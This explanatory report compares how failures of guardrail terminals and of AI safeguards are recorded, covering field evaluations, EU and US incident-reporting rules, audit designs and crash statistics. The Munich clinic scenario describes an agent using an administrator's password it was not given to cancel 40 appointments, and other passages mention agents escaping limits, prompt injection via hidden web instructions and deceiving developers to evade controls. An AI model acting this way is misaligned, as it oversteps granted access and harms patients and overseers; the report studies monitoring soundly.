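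Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The blocked questions went to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an update in August cut these diversions by about 85% in testing. By design, the filter still blocks a "safety margin" of questions that are very probably harmless. Blocking them is part of the filter's approved task, but Anthropic counts them as false positives. That is the right choice, because a student with a question about cells gets a worse answer whether or not the block was intended.

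The rate of wrongful blocking also depends on the denominator. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter stops 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, it stops 990 harmful ones and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. The developer can accurately say that the filter blocks one legitimate request in 1,000, and a critic can just as accurately say that 91% of its blocks are mistakes.

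Published refusal rates usually combine the two kinds of block. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's filter refused 0.38% of real traffic and that the new one refuses 0.05%. Even when the average is this low, a few users can be refused often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%.

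A safeguard can fail by allowing harmful use or by blocking legitimate use, and a developer can always reduce one kind of failure by accepting more of the other. A figure for only one of them is therefore weak evidence of a safeguard's quality. OpenAI reported that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, but conceded that they could hinder legitimate users. In September 2026, OpenAI assessed unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals together for GPT-6 Astra and reported an improvement in both.

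## Who records how roadside hardware performs

To work out how often a guardrail terminal fails, someone has to know which model each car hit, how the car hit it, how bad the injuries were, and how many other cars hit the same model without harm. In the United States, different organizations usually hold these facts, and few routinely share their records.

### Six partial records

| Who | What they know | What they lack |
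|---|---|---|
| Police | Time, place and a rough grade for each injury | The terminal's model, and hits that nobody reports |
| Maintenance crews | Damage to the terminal and the cost of repair | Injuries |
| Hospitals | Injuries in detail | Freedom to share patients' records |
| Federal crash investigators | Nearly everything about a crash | Time to cover more than a few crashes |
| Manufacturers | Designs and changes to them | Staff at the roadside |
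| Litigants | Crashes that look like failures | Crashes in which the terminal worked |

Researchers usually start with police reports, because states keep them in searchable databases. But few officers can tell one terminal from another, according to *Continuous Evaluation of In-Service Highway Safety Feature Performance* (Mak and Sicking, 2002), a study for Arizona's transportation department. Officers can also seldom distinguish a hit on the side of a terminal from a hit on the guardrail behind it. This is a serious gap, because side impacts made up seven of the 15 crashes that the ET-Plus task force chose to illustrate how terminals fail.

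Police databases can be wrong about whether a car hit a guardrail. NCHRP's *In-Service Performance of Traffic Barriers* (2003), a guide from a research program that the states fund, describes a 1991 Texas study of 987 non-fatal crashes that the state had coded as guardrail collisions. The researcher, Griffin, read the original police reports and found that in 116 of the crashes, the car had not hit a guardrail. In another 115, Griffin could not tell which part of the guardrail the car had hit.

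Maintenance crews see damage from many hits that the police never hear about. A New York team inspected 62 turned-down guardrail ends in 1981 and found signs of 61 impacts, mostly dents, scratches and paint marks. The team found only one police report, although such reports were hard to obtain. Crews often keep good records of repair costs, because many states bill the driver. But a crew that arrives after the ambulance has left does not know how badly anyone was hurt, and the police report that might include this information is often missing. In an Iowa study of cable guardrail, researchers could match only 31 of 60 maintenance reports to a police report.

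Hospital records are probably the best source on injuries, according to FHWA (2021), but patient privacy makes them hard to get. The Wisconsin researchers who compared police grades with hospital records were still able to link the two.

NHTSA's special crash investigators produce the most complete records. They examine the scene and the car, and sometimes obtain hospital records. But NHTSA has only three such teams nationwide, and some of their reports on crashes into barrier terminals were still unpublished four years after the investigation. State police also have reconstruction teams, but FHWA advises highway agencies not to rely on them. Those teams collect evidence for possible court cases and may not be free to share it. In Massachusetts, a plan to use their reports failed after a change of personnel.

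A manufacturer can know more about its product than the government does. Trinity narrowed the ET-Plus's guide channels in 2005, and FHWA learned of the change from Joshua Harman in 2012. But manufacturers don't go to crash scenes, and a company facing lawsuits has little reason to publicize the crashes it hears about.

Harman supplied nearly a fifth of the cases that FHWA gathered for the ET-Plus crash study, more than Washington State did. A rival with money at stake may search harder for failures than a road agency that has other work to do, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without also counting the crashes in which the hardware worked.

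### Why there were so few field evaluations

An in-service performance evaluation, or field evaluation, combines several of these records to find out how installed hardware performs in real crashes. GAO counted a study as a formal evaluation only if researchers both analyzed crash data and visited crash sites soon after the crashes. It found 14 such evaluations published since 1993. Of the 44 states that answered its survey in 2016, six had conducted one in the previous ten years.

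Other states made less formal efforts. One state installed each new product at a sample of sites and watched it for 12 to 18 months before approving it for general use. This was a sensible precaution, but the state did not publish the results, so other states could not learn from them.

Most states also lacked a complete inventory of their hardware. Twenty-nine told GAO that they had made some effort to inventory terminals and crash cushions. Eighteen of those efforts were still under way, including 12 that had started in 2014 or later. The ET-Plus verdict came in October 2014, so the controversy may have prompted some of these newer efforts.

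Engineers had been recommending field evaluations since 1971, when an NCHRP report proposed treating every new device as experimental until it had a good record on the road. FHWA adopted the idea in the 1980s. A device that passed its crash tests became "experimental," and FHWA would upgrade it to "operational" if a field evaluation went well. Only a few states carried out the evaluations, and FHWA dropped the experimental category in 1993. When FHWA accepted the ET-Plus in 2000, federal policy no longer called for a trial on the road before general use.

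NCHRP suggests that the states were reluctant because they had no standard procedure, the work took a lot of labor, and they saw no benefit in it. The last reason is understandable, since each state had to pay for any study it did, even though every other state could use the results.

One problem with the experimental category, according to Mak and Sicking, is that cars rarely hit a device installed in only a few places. Suppose a state installed 50 new terminals and cars hit each one once every ten years, for a total of five crashes a year. If 5% of crashes caused a serious or fatal injury, the top of the range FHWA gives for typical Report 350 terminals, the state would see one such crash every four years. By the time it had enough crashes to judge the terminal, the manufacturer might have replaced the design.

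The lack of field evidence affected design as well as approval. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Multi-State In-Service Performance Evaluations of Roadside Safety Hardware* (2022), roadside hardware has evolved largely in response to changes in crash-test rules rather than to its record on the road.

### The FHWA pilot of 2015–2019

After the ET-Plus controversy, FHWA tested whether ordinary road crews could collect the missing data. It did not set out to compare terminals. The agency worked with the transportation departments of California, Massachusetts, Missouri and Pennsylvania, and with the Pennsylvania Turnpike Commission.

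The pilot had two tiers. If nobody left the scene in an ambulance, a maintenance worker photographed the wrecked terminal and, in some places, filled in a form. If an ambulance took someone away, the state alerted FHWA, which identified the terminal from photographs and asked NHTSA to send its special investigators, who usually arrived within one to three days. Massachusetts used its own staff for every crash.

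The agencies documented 567 crashes, and the table covers all but about 60 that turned out not to meet the pilot's criteria. The X-Lite, X-Tension and MAX-Tension are telescoping terminals, which absorb energy through friction as their parts slide along one another. The SoftStop, MSKT and MAX-Tension are newer designs that passed the MASH tests.

| Terminal | No ambulance | Ambulance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
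| SKT | 116 | 18 | 134 |
| ET-Plus, four-inch | 107 | 24 | 131 |
| X-Lite | 88 | 21 | 109 |
| ET-Plus, five-inch | 27 | 2 | 29 |
| ET-2000 | 20 | 7 | 27 |
| SoftStop | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| FLEAT | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| ET-Plus, width unknown | 17 | 1 | 18 |
| MSKT | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| X-Tension and MAX-Tension | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 414 | 92 | 506 |

At least 11 of the ambulance cases were fatal crashes, eight in Missouri and three in Pennsylvania.

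Rates calculated from these counts can mislead, because Missouri collected ambulance cases from the whole state but minor crashes from only two maintenance districts. An ambulance took someone away from 45% of the SoftStop crashes and 13% of the SKT crashes, which makes the newer SoftStop look far more dangerous, but all ten of its ambulance cases came from Missouri. The two districts contributed nine minor SoftStop crashes. If they had a quarter of the state's SoftStop crashes, a figure invented for illustration, there would have been about 36 minor ones statewide. Including all of them would lower the ambulance share in Missouri from 53% to 22%.

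Malcolm Ray and Christine Carrigan, the engineers who wrote the pilot's final report, warn against any such comparison. The cases were neither all the crashes in an area nor a random sample of them. Most models also had too few cases; Ray and Carrigan recommend planning for at least 110 for each common model. An ambulance ride is a poor measure of injury, because crews sometimes take people to the hospital as a precaution.

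The pilot also left out side impacts because the crash-test standards did not account for them. A field study with that rule cannot show what the tests have missed, which is one of the main reasons for doing one. Ray and Carrigan recommend dropping the rule, but their reason is that road crews often arrive after the car has gone and cannot tell how it hit the terminal.

Collecting the crash data went fairly smoothly. In Massachusetts, the worker who already arranged towing and repairs also documented the crashes. The state had long photographed damaged property before and after repair for its insurance claims, so the pilot added little work. Missouri gave police and road crews a dashboard card with pictures of the terminals, and California later copied the idea. Smartphone cameras were usually good enough for the photographs.

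The data the states collected were patchy. FHWA had asked for eight photographs per crash, but many Massachusetts files had two, and Missouri crews took four on average. The Pennsylvania transportation department had to exclude 45 of its 137 cases, mostly because crews had repaired the terminal before anyone identified it. California took about nine photographs per crash, but no expert had been available to study them by the time the final report came out.

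FHWA considers the pilot a success because agencies fitted data collection into their normal work with only minor changes. The agencies showed that they could photograph wrecked terminals. But no agency checked its cases against police records to see which crashes it had missed, and nobody analyzed the data to estimate how any terminal performed. Both steps are necessary to calculate a failure rate.

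Ray and Carrigan's most useful advice is to record minor and severe crashes in the same way, even if it seems efficient to send experts to the worst crashes and let a road crew photograph the rest. Suppose only the experts check whether a terminal's posts were the right type, and they find the wrong posts in a third of the severe crashes. Nobody can say whether that is unusual, because nobody checked the posts in the minor crashes. Agencies should also give a case number to any crash they learn of too late to document, so that it still counts in the total.

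### Keeping safety data out of lawsuits

A state's careful records of bad crashes may be used as evidence in lawsuits against it. But according to FHWA, a federal law, 23 U.S.C. 409, bars the use of highway safety data in injury lawsuits if an agency created the data to improve safety on roads that qualify for federal safety funding. FHWA advises agencies to ask their lawyers whether the law would cover a field evaluation.

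The argument for this protection is that without it, a state's safest legal course would be to collect no data. That would leave engineers with less evidence than they have now, without giving injured people any better evidence.

The argument against keeping highway safety data out of court is that someone hurt by a badly installed terminal may be unable to use the best proof that the state knew about the problem. Lawsuits also uncover things that regulators miss. Harman's case made public Trinity's email about changing the ET-Plus "with no announcement", though that was a company document rather than highway safety data.

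The protection seems justified if the agency publishes its findings, because drivers and other states can then act on them even if a jury never sees them. FHWA put the pilot's case files online after removing personal details. The protection is much harder to defend when a state keeps its findings from the public as well as the courts. The protection has also not been enough to get the studies done. Officials in four of the five states GAO interviewed blamed cost, missing data or both.

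### Joining the records that already exist

Highway agencies could learn a lot about how roadside hardware performs by combining files they already have. Mak and Sicking propose linking four of them by location: highway and traffic data, accident reports, maintenance records, and an inventory of roadside hardware. If a police report gives the milepost of a crash, the agency can use the inventory to identify the terminal there, even if the officer could not. The maintenance file adds the damage and the repair cost, and the traffic file adds the number of vehicles that passed.

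Staff would visit sites or read the original police reports when the computer files didn't answer a question, and specialists would investigate selected crashes in depth. A field trial on cable barriers in Phoenix showed that road crews and police could manage the extra data collection. The second edition of AASHTO's *Manual for Assessing Safety Hardware* (MASH, 2016) also contains guidelines for in-service evaluation.

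The scheme depends on an accurate inventory. If a contractor replaces a wrecked terminal with a different model and nobody updates the inventory, the next crash there will count against the wrong product. AI developers have less trouble with this because they know which version of a model was running on a given day.

Texas had no inventory of its roadside devices in 2004, when the Texas A&M Transportation Institute designed an evaluation procedure for the state. According to the National Academies committee, the maintenance worker who repaired a terminal would note its type and answer yes or no to whether it had performed as intended, and suspicious cases would get a second inspection. This is cheap, but it requires a repair worker to make a judgment that experts found difficult in the ET-Plus study. FHWA now recommends instead that data collectors record only facts, partly because anyone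 can request a public agency's records and could be misled by a hasty opinion in them.

The first comprehensive manual for such studies was NCHRP Report 490, published in 2003. Its researchers tried out their methods in parts of Connecticut, Iowa and North Carolina, and a separate team then tested the manual in Washington State. To estimate how many hits go unreported, crews regularly inspect a sample of barriers for new marks. NCHRP concedes that a quick study in a small area may have too few crashes to be reliable, while a long one across several states may finish after officials have had to decide.

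In 2022, NCHRP published new national guidelines, Research Report 1010, which require less of the states at the start. States generally need at least a crash database, according to TRB's *In-Service Performance Evaluation* (2022), and a spreadsheet template helps with the calculations.

Like the FHWA pilot, the 2022 guidelines have two tiers. The pilot sent experts to severe crashes and road crews to minor ones. The National Academies' *Data Collection Practices for Use with In-Service Performance Evaluations* (2024) explains that under the guidelines, a state first does a routine evaluation of all its crashes using data it already has, then sends people into the field only if that evaluation leaves important questions open.

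For terminals, the analysts check whether the car stopped, changed direction or passed through as the designers intended. They also look at whether anything entered the passenger compartment, whether the car rolled over or hit something else, and how severe the worst injury was. One measure compares the risk from different directions of impact, including side impacts, which the pilot did not count.

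The routine evaluation could still miss a bad product. If a state does not know which model is installed where, its analysts can only judge all terminals together. Suppose serious injuries occur in 5% of crashes into most models but 15% of crashes into one model, which accounts for a tenth of all terminal crashes. The overall rate would be 6%. If that looked acceptable, as it might well, the state would never start the investigation that could identify the dangerous model.

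### The states' joint study

Eight states are trying out the new guidelines together: Alabama, Arizona, Florida, Illinois, Iowa, Massachusetts, Tennessee and Texas. The Transportation Pooled Fund Program's *In-Service Performance Evaluation (ISPE) of Roadway Safety Features* puts their pledges at $780,000, which is roughly the price of 14 full-scale crash tests. The states supply the data and a contractor analyzes them, so differences between states' results are less likely to come from differences in method.

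Arizona leads the study, which began in July 2022 under a contract due to end on September 30, 2026. The Arizona Department of Transportation reported the work as 40% complete in its progress report for the last quarter of 2025. In its *Quarterly Progress Report* for January to March 2026, the department reported 50%, with six months left, and said it expected no problems with the schedule.

By then the participating states had approved five reports, one each for Illinois, Arizona, Iowa, Massachusetts and Alabama. All five covered longitudinal barriers, the guardrail and similar barriers that run between the terminals. The first report on terminals and crash cushions, from Arizona, was still a draft, and the contractor had not yet begun the first analysis combining data from several states.

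## Who records how AI safeguards perform

A highway department may learn of a crash only when a road crew finds the wrecked terminal. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers, by contrast, receives every request, so it can record what the user asked, what the model answered, and which versions of the model and its filters were running. Few people outside the company can see those records, and most of the new reporting laws apply only after someone has been seriously harmed.

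### What each party can see

To calculate a safeguard's failure rate, someone has to know its exposure and which model and safeguards were running at each failure.

| Who | Model version | Safeguard version | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes, if it logs every change | Yes, for use on its own servers |
| Business that builds on a model | Usually | Its own safeguards, but not always the developer's | Yes, for its own customers |
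| Outside researchers | Usually | Seldom | Number of tests, not of real uses |
| Public incident databases | Sometimes | Hardly ever | No |
| Courts | Yes, if a party demands the records | Yes, if a party demands the records | Seldom |
| Regulators | If the company reports it | If the company reports it | Seldom |

A developer's logs are the fullest of these records, but they don't show what a user intended. Rao and colleagues note in their study for NIST that even Clio, Anthropic's tool for finding patterns across many conversations, cannot determine intent. Developers also ask users for feedback, but one participant in the study's workshops expected only unhappy people to answer pop-up surveys.

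A developer's list of suspended accounts is even harder to interpret. If suspensions double, misuse may have doubled, or the developer may have become better at spotting it. Developers also publish little about how they respond when users break their rules.

A business that builds on a model can see consequences that the developer cannot. If a bank's AI agent pays the wrong person, the bank knows who lost money and how much, while the developer has only the text of the session. But the bank may not know that the developer changed a filter the night before. The task may also have involved the model, a browser tool and the bank's database, each with a separate log, and someone has to match the entries to find where the failure happened.

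A developer may be unable to share its records because it has promised its business customers privacy. Some employees also ask chatbots work questions through personal accounts, which their employer cannot monitor.

Outside researchers know how many requests they made and how many got past the safeguards, so they can calculate a failure rate, but only for requests they chose themselves. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have agreed, with some exceptions, to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including a version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator who runs the same requests on both versions can measure how much protection the additional safeguards provide. The code does not promise evaluators access to users' conversations.

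Public databases of AI incidents include the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Each has its own criteria for what counts as an incident. A workshop participant complained that entries depend heavily on news coverage. Claude sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, and the databases could hardly have listed it until Anthropic published it 83 days later. Entries may also increase because journalists have become more interested in AI, even if safeguards are no worse.

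The databases are still useful as a catalog of what can go wrong, and testers can turn the entries into new tests. They are poor at capturing small harms spread across many people. If a chatbot makes thousands of people slightly more reckless, no single case may be worth reporting.

Courts can force a company to hand over its records, as happened in Harman's lawsuit against Trinity. But the parties to an injury case mostly want the records of one injury, and have little reason to count the times the same safeguard worked.

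### Reporting duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems include some that identify people biometrically or assist courts. An ordinary chatbot or coding agent is usually not classed as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 73* (official text, including the July 2026 amendments) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The firm notes that industry has criticized many of these terms as vague.

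The provider must report within 15 days of learning about the incident. It has 10 days if someone has died, and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a widespread infringement of EU law. The report goes to the authority that supervises the market in the country where the incident happened. That authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the European Commission immediately. If a company built the system on its own general-purpose model, it generally reports to the Commission's AI Office instead. The article does not require anyone to publish the reports.

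Under one provision, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes until it has told the authorities. A similar rule would have helped FHWA's guardrail pilot, which lost cases because of early repairs. Evidence is easier to preserve with AI than with guardrails, because the developer can keep a copy of the old version while it repairs the system.

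The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the same providers to collect and analyze data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime, including data from the businesses that use it. These data could provide the exposure figures that incident reports lack, although police forces need not share sensitive operational data.

Few companies have to do any of this yet. Articles 72 and 73 formally began to apply on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that define a high-risk system. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to a list of sensitive uses, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

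Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus* treats the monitoring and reporting duties as binding on the makers of some of these products since August 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the new regulation, because a company can hardly report on a high-risk system before the rule that classifies it as high-risk applies. Systems already on the market when the rules first apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

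In June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the bodies that will oversee the EU AI Act, according to Forkast. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025, but did not issue a draft until September 26, according to its announcement, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system for harmful patterns. The definition of a serious incident does not suit that aim well, because it mostly covers grave harm that has already happened.

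The rules for general-purpose models are further along. Developers whose models carry "systemic risk," roughly the most capable ones, must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026. Developers can comply by following the code of practice or by other means.

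The code requires a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Updates follow every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. A serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, must be reported within five days.

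The code covers safeguards more directly than Article 73 does. The developer must explain the root cause of the incident, including the inputs and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed, though it can leave this out of the first report. It must also describe related patterns, such as data on near misses, but only in connection with a serious incident. The code does not require the developer to report how many times the safeguard worked.

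The European Commission published its official template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. That may encourage companies to report, but it does not stop an injured person from suing over the incident itself.

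### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them and requires their developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

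The law counts four kinds of incident. The first is tampering with or stealing a model's weights, and the second is losing control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which is broadly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

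Most failures of AI safeguards fall far below this threshold. If someone gets past a filter and obtains working malware, the developer doesn't have to report it to California unless it results in a catastrophe. The deception category is the exception, because it covers a dangerous failure before anyone is hurt.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

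| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Who reads the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, other serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or AI Office | No required publication of reports |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No required publication of reports |
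| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report from the office |

California exempts the individual reports from its public records law, so as of December 2026 the public learns about safeguard failures mainly from company disclosures, journalists, researchers and lawsuits.

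### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues investigated why monitoring is difficult. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal officials, 26 invited outside experts and 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, although the report gives a total of more than 250. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by topic, along with excerpts from 87 papers.

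The quotations come from notes, because nobody recorded the sessions. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers, though people could choose more than one role. The study is good evidence of what informed people found difficult in spring 2025, but it did not measure how common each problem was or inspect any company's monitoring. The workshops also took place before the EU code was finished and before either state law was signed.

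Participants described a "lack of incentives to report incidents." A company that reports a failure faces embarrassment and legal risk, while its competitors can learn from the report without facing either. State highway departments had a similar reason not to pay for field evaluations, since every other state could use the results.

Some participants who wanted to report a problem did not know where to do so. One could not tell where to report a model's bad behavior as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. The two are often hard to separate. For example, a web page with hidden instructions that make an agent send out private files may be exploiting a weakness in the model, the browser tool or both.

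Others had trouble deciding what to measure and how to respond to the anomalies they found. They also mentioned the cost, especially for agents, whose tasks can run for a long time and produce lengthy records. Having people check those records adds to the cost, and some organizations lack staff who can do it well.

Newer laws partly settle where to report incidents, at least the most serious ones. They do much less to encourage companies to look for failures. A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident puts no pressure on a company that has not noticed it.

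### One failure traced through every channel

Suppose a clinic in Munich uses an AI agent to manage its appointments. A software company built the agent on an American developer's model and allowed the agent to move appointments but not cancel them. One Friday night an urgent case comes in and the schedule is full. The agent finds an administrator's password in a shared file, logs in with it and cancels 40 appointments. On Monday the staff rebook everyone, but one patient has to wait six weeks for a scan.

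| Channel | Would it have a record? |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Yes, in its logs, but unmarked unless a monitor flags the session |
| Software company | Yes, if it logs the agent's actions |
| Clinic | Yes, as 40 cancellations by the administrator |
| Outside researchers | No, unless one of the companies shares it |
| Incident databases | Only if somebody makes the case public |
| Courts | Only if somebody sues |
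| Article 73 | Probably not, since scheduling is not an obvious high-risk use |
| EU code of practice | Only if the delay seriously harms the patient and the developer finds out |
| California and New York | Probably not |

The clinic's record is the most misleading because it lists the wrong culprit. The developer could discover that the agent had used a password nobody gave it, but would not know about the patient. The software company is best placed to connect the password to what happened to the patient, but only if the clinic complains and someone checks the agent's log before it is deleted.

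Now suppose the late scan shows a tumor that has grown. The agent did the same thing, but the case may now count as serious harm to health. A developer that follows the code would have 15 days to report it after learning that its model was involved.

If the same failure happened at 20 other clinics and every patient there got a new appointment in time, nobody would have to report those cases. The AI Office would see only the harmful case, one of 21, and wouldn't know how common the failure was or what the harmless cases had in common with the harmful one. Ray and Carrigan's advice to record minor and severe crashes in the same way applies here.

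### The developer reports on itself

A developer could find the Munich case faster than anyone else by searching its logs for agents that used passwords they had not been given. It could then match each case to a model version. It could also count the sessions in which an agent met a similar restriction and stopped, which it would need to calculate a failure rate. Users' conversations and the details of the filters would stay inside the company.

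The company chooses what to search for and what to disclose beyond the legal minimum. A participant in NIST's workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring after so many compliance failures. The company's lawyers may also prefer that it not search, because a search that finds a failure creates documents that a plaintiff can demand later.

The EU code partly corrects this. Its signatories must also check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and make it easy for users and business customers to report problems. A developer could learn of a public scandal from these sources, but would not learn of 40 canceled appointments that the clinic had blamed on its administrator.

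Self-reporting would be more convincing if developers published how they looked for incidents along with what they found. Readers could then see whether "no serious incidents" meant that staff had searched every agent session for misused passwords or had waited for complaints.

### A confidential body pools near misses

Since 1976, NASA has run a system that lets airline pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States report near misses in confidence. A similar body for AI could accept reports from developers, software companies and businesses such as the clinic, remove the names and look for patterns.

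The body could notice a problem that looks like a fluke to each company. Suppose five developers' agents use the same browser tool, and a flaw in it lets an agent escape its limits about once every three months at each company. Each developer would see about four odd cases a year, while the body would see about 20, all involving the same tool.

Pooling could also reduce the fear of liability if the law kept the reports out of court, as US law does with highway safety data. The protection should cover the reports but not the underlying logs, because otherwise a company could keep evidence of an injury out of court by reporting it.

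The main objection is that the number of reports would not measure how often safeguards fail. A careful company that searches its logs every day would file more reports than a careless one, so a ranking by reports would penalize the more careful company. The body would also hold a collection of working methods for bypassing AI safeguards, which attackers would want. Strict confidentiality could also leave the public unaware of a flaw for months, although the body could describe the flaw without naming the company once developers had fixed it.

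### An outside body reads the logs

Auditors with access to the logs could search for failures whether or not the company was willing to, including failures that the developer had not thought of. They could also count both failures and uses, and apply the same definitions to every company. This is the strongest design for measuring failure rates, because it is the only one in which someone other than the developer controls both counts.

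This design also has the most serious privacy problem. People discuss illnesses, debts and marriages with chatbots, and few expect an auditor to read what they write. Removing names is not enough, because timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help someone identify the user, as Chan and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, warn. In the Munich case, anyone who worked at the clinic would recognize an entry about 40 cancellations on a Friday night.

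As a compromise, the auditors could write the search and supervise while the developer runs it on its own servers. Only totals would leave the company. To check that the search worked, the auditors would read a small random sample of sessions on site, under strict rules. This arrangement would also protect trade secrets, such as how a filter makes its decisions. It has some precedent, since OpenAI and Anthropic already have outside evaluators working inside their companies.

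The compromise loses detail, which the developers of Clio call a trade-off between privacy and granularity. Totals coarse enough to hide one user can also hide a rare failure. Some logs may be unavailable altogether if a company has promised its business customers that nobody else will see their data.

A 2026 EU regulation gives the AI Office legal powers that could support such access. The office can order companies to provide access to their AI systems, explain them and keep relevant data. It can also inspect companies' premises, copy their records and appoint independent experts to help. With some exceptions, these powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so they should include the main chatbots. A company that refuses to cooperate can face penalties for each day of delay.

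These powers are for enforcing the law, however, and the AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. When it finds a violation or makes a company's commitments binding, it must publish the decision and name the company. The regulation does not require it to measure failure rates routinely or to publish them. The office would also need enough specialists to interpret what it collected, and under the regulation the Commission should give it adequate staff and money.

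### Models that anyone can download

All three designs depend on somebody keeping a central log, but nobody keeps one for a model whose weights are public. One participant told NIST that such models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract."

Only some safeguards are included when a model's weights are copied. Refusal training is, but a new owner can retrain the model to remove it. Filters and limits on agents work only if the person running the copy installs them, and no one can suspend the account of a user who runs the model at home. An incident report that names the right model might therefore still be misleading, because thousands of altered copies share that name.

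Exposure is just as hard to measure. One downloaded copy may sit unused on a laptop while another serves a million customers. If downloads doubled and the number of known misuse cases stayed the same, nobody could tell whether the safeguards had improved.

Companies that host open models for paying customers can still log requests, and businesses that build products on those models can report failures like anyone else. The EU code suggests watching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use a model. These methods are more likely to find careless or public misuse than misuse by someone who runs a private copy to avoid attention.

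Open models have an advantage for research because a scientist can keep an exact copy and repeat a test on it years later. Anyone can also measure how much retraining it takes to remove the model's refusals. Developers have good reason to measure this before they publish the weights, because afterwards they cannot count the failures or take the model back.

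## Comparing failure rates when serious failures are rare

Researchers in Wisconsin found that four of 44 crashes into the ET-Plus guardrail terminal were fatal, compared with three of 407 into a rival, the SKT. They still declined to call the ET-Plus more dangerous. Most crashes into a terminal cause no serious injuries, so even a large set of records may include only a few deaths, and such small counts are easy to misinterpret.

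### From 28,831 crash reports to 451

In *Statistical In-Service Safety Performance Evaluation of Guardrail End Treatments*, Chitturi, Bremer and colleagues (2017) started with police reports from Wisconsin's state highways from 2005 to 2013. They read by hand every report in which the officer had named a guardrail, bridge rail, crash cushion or similar object as the first or most harmful thing the vehicle hit.

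| Step | Crashes left |
|---|---|
| Reports that might involve a guardrail end | 28,831 |
| The vehicle did hit a guardrail end | 2,844 |
| The team could identify the type of end | 1,300 |
| Without downstream ends and one special design | 1,012 |
| Without motorcycles, large trucks and buses | 955 |

The team excluded 1,544 of the real terminal crashes, more than half, because it could not tell which terminal the car had hit. It had looked for the terminals in photographs from a state van that takes a picture every hundredth of a mile and is meant to cover the highway network every three years. But the van does not cover ramps, and some police reports gave the wrong location or none. The excluded crashes were probably not a random selection, since ramp crashes were more likely to be among them, so losing them could have biased the results as well as making them less precise.

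The 955 crashes included 44 into the ET-Plus and 407 into the SKT, a total of 451.

| Worst injury in the crash | ET-Plus | SKT |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 4 | 3 |
| Incapacitating injury | 3 | 36 |
| Lesser visible injury | 5 | 52 |
| Possible injury | 4 | 40 |
| None | 28 | 276 |
| Total | 44 | 407 |

ET-Plus crashes were fatal about 12 times as often as SKT crashes (9.1% against 0.7%). The rates of other outcomes were similar. Nobody was hurt in 64% of the ET-Plus crashes and 68% of the SKT crashes, and incapacitating injuries were slightly less common with the ET-Plus.

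### Fisher's exact test

If the choice of terminal made no difference to how badly people were hurt, the 44 ET-Plus crashes would be like a random sample of all 451 crashes, seven of which were fatal. A random sample of that size would include 0.7 fatal crashes on average, and four or more only about 0.2% of the time.

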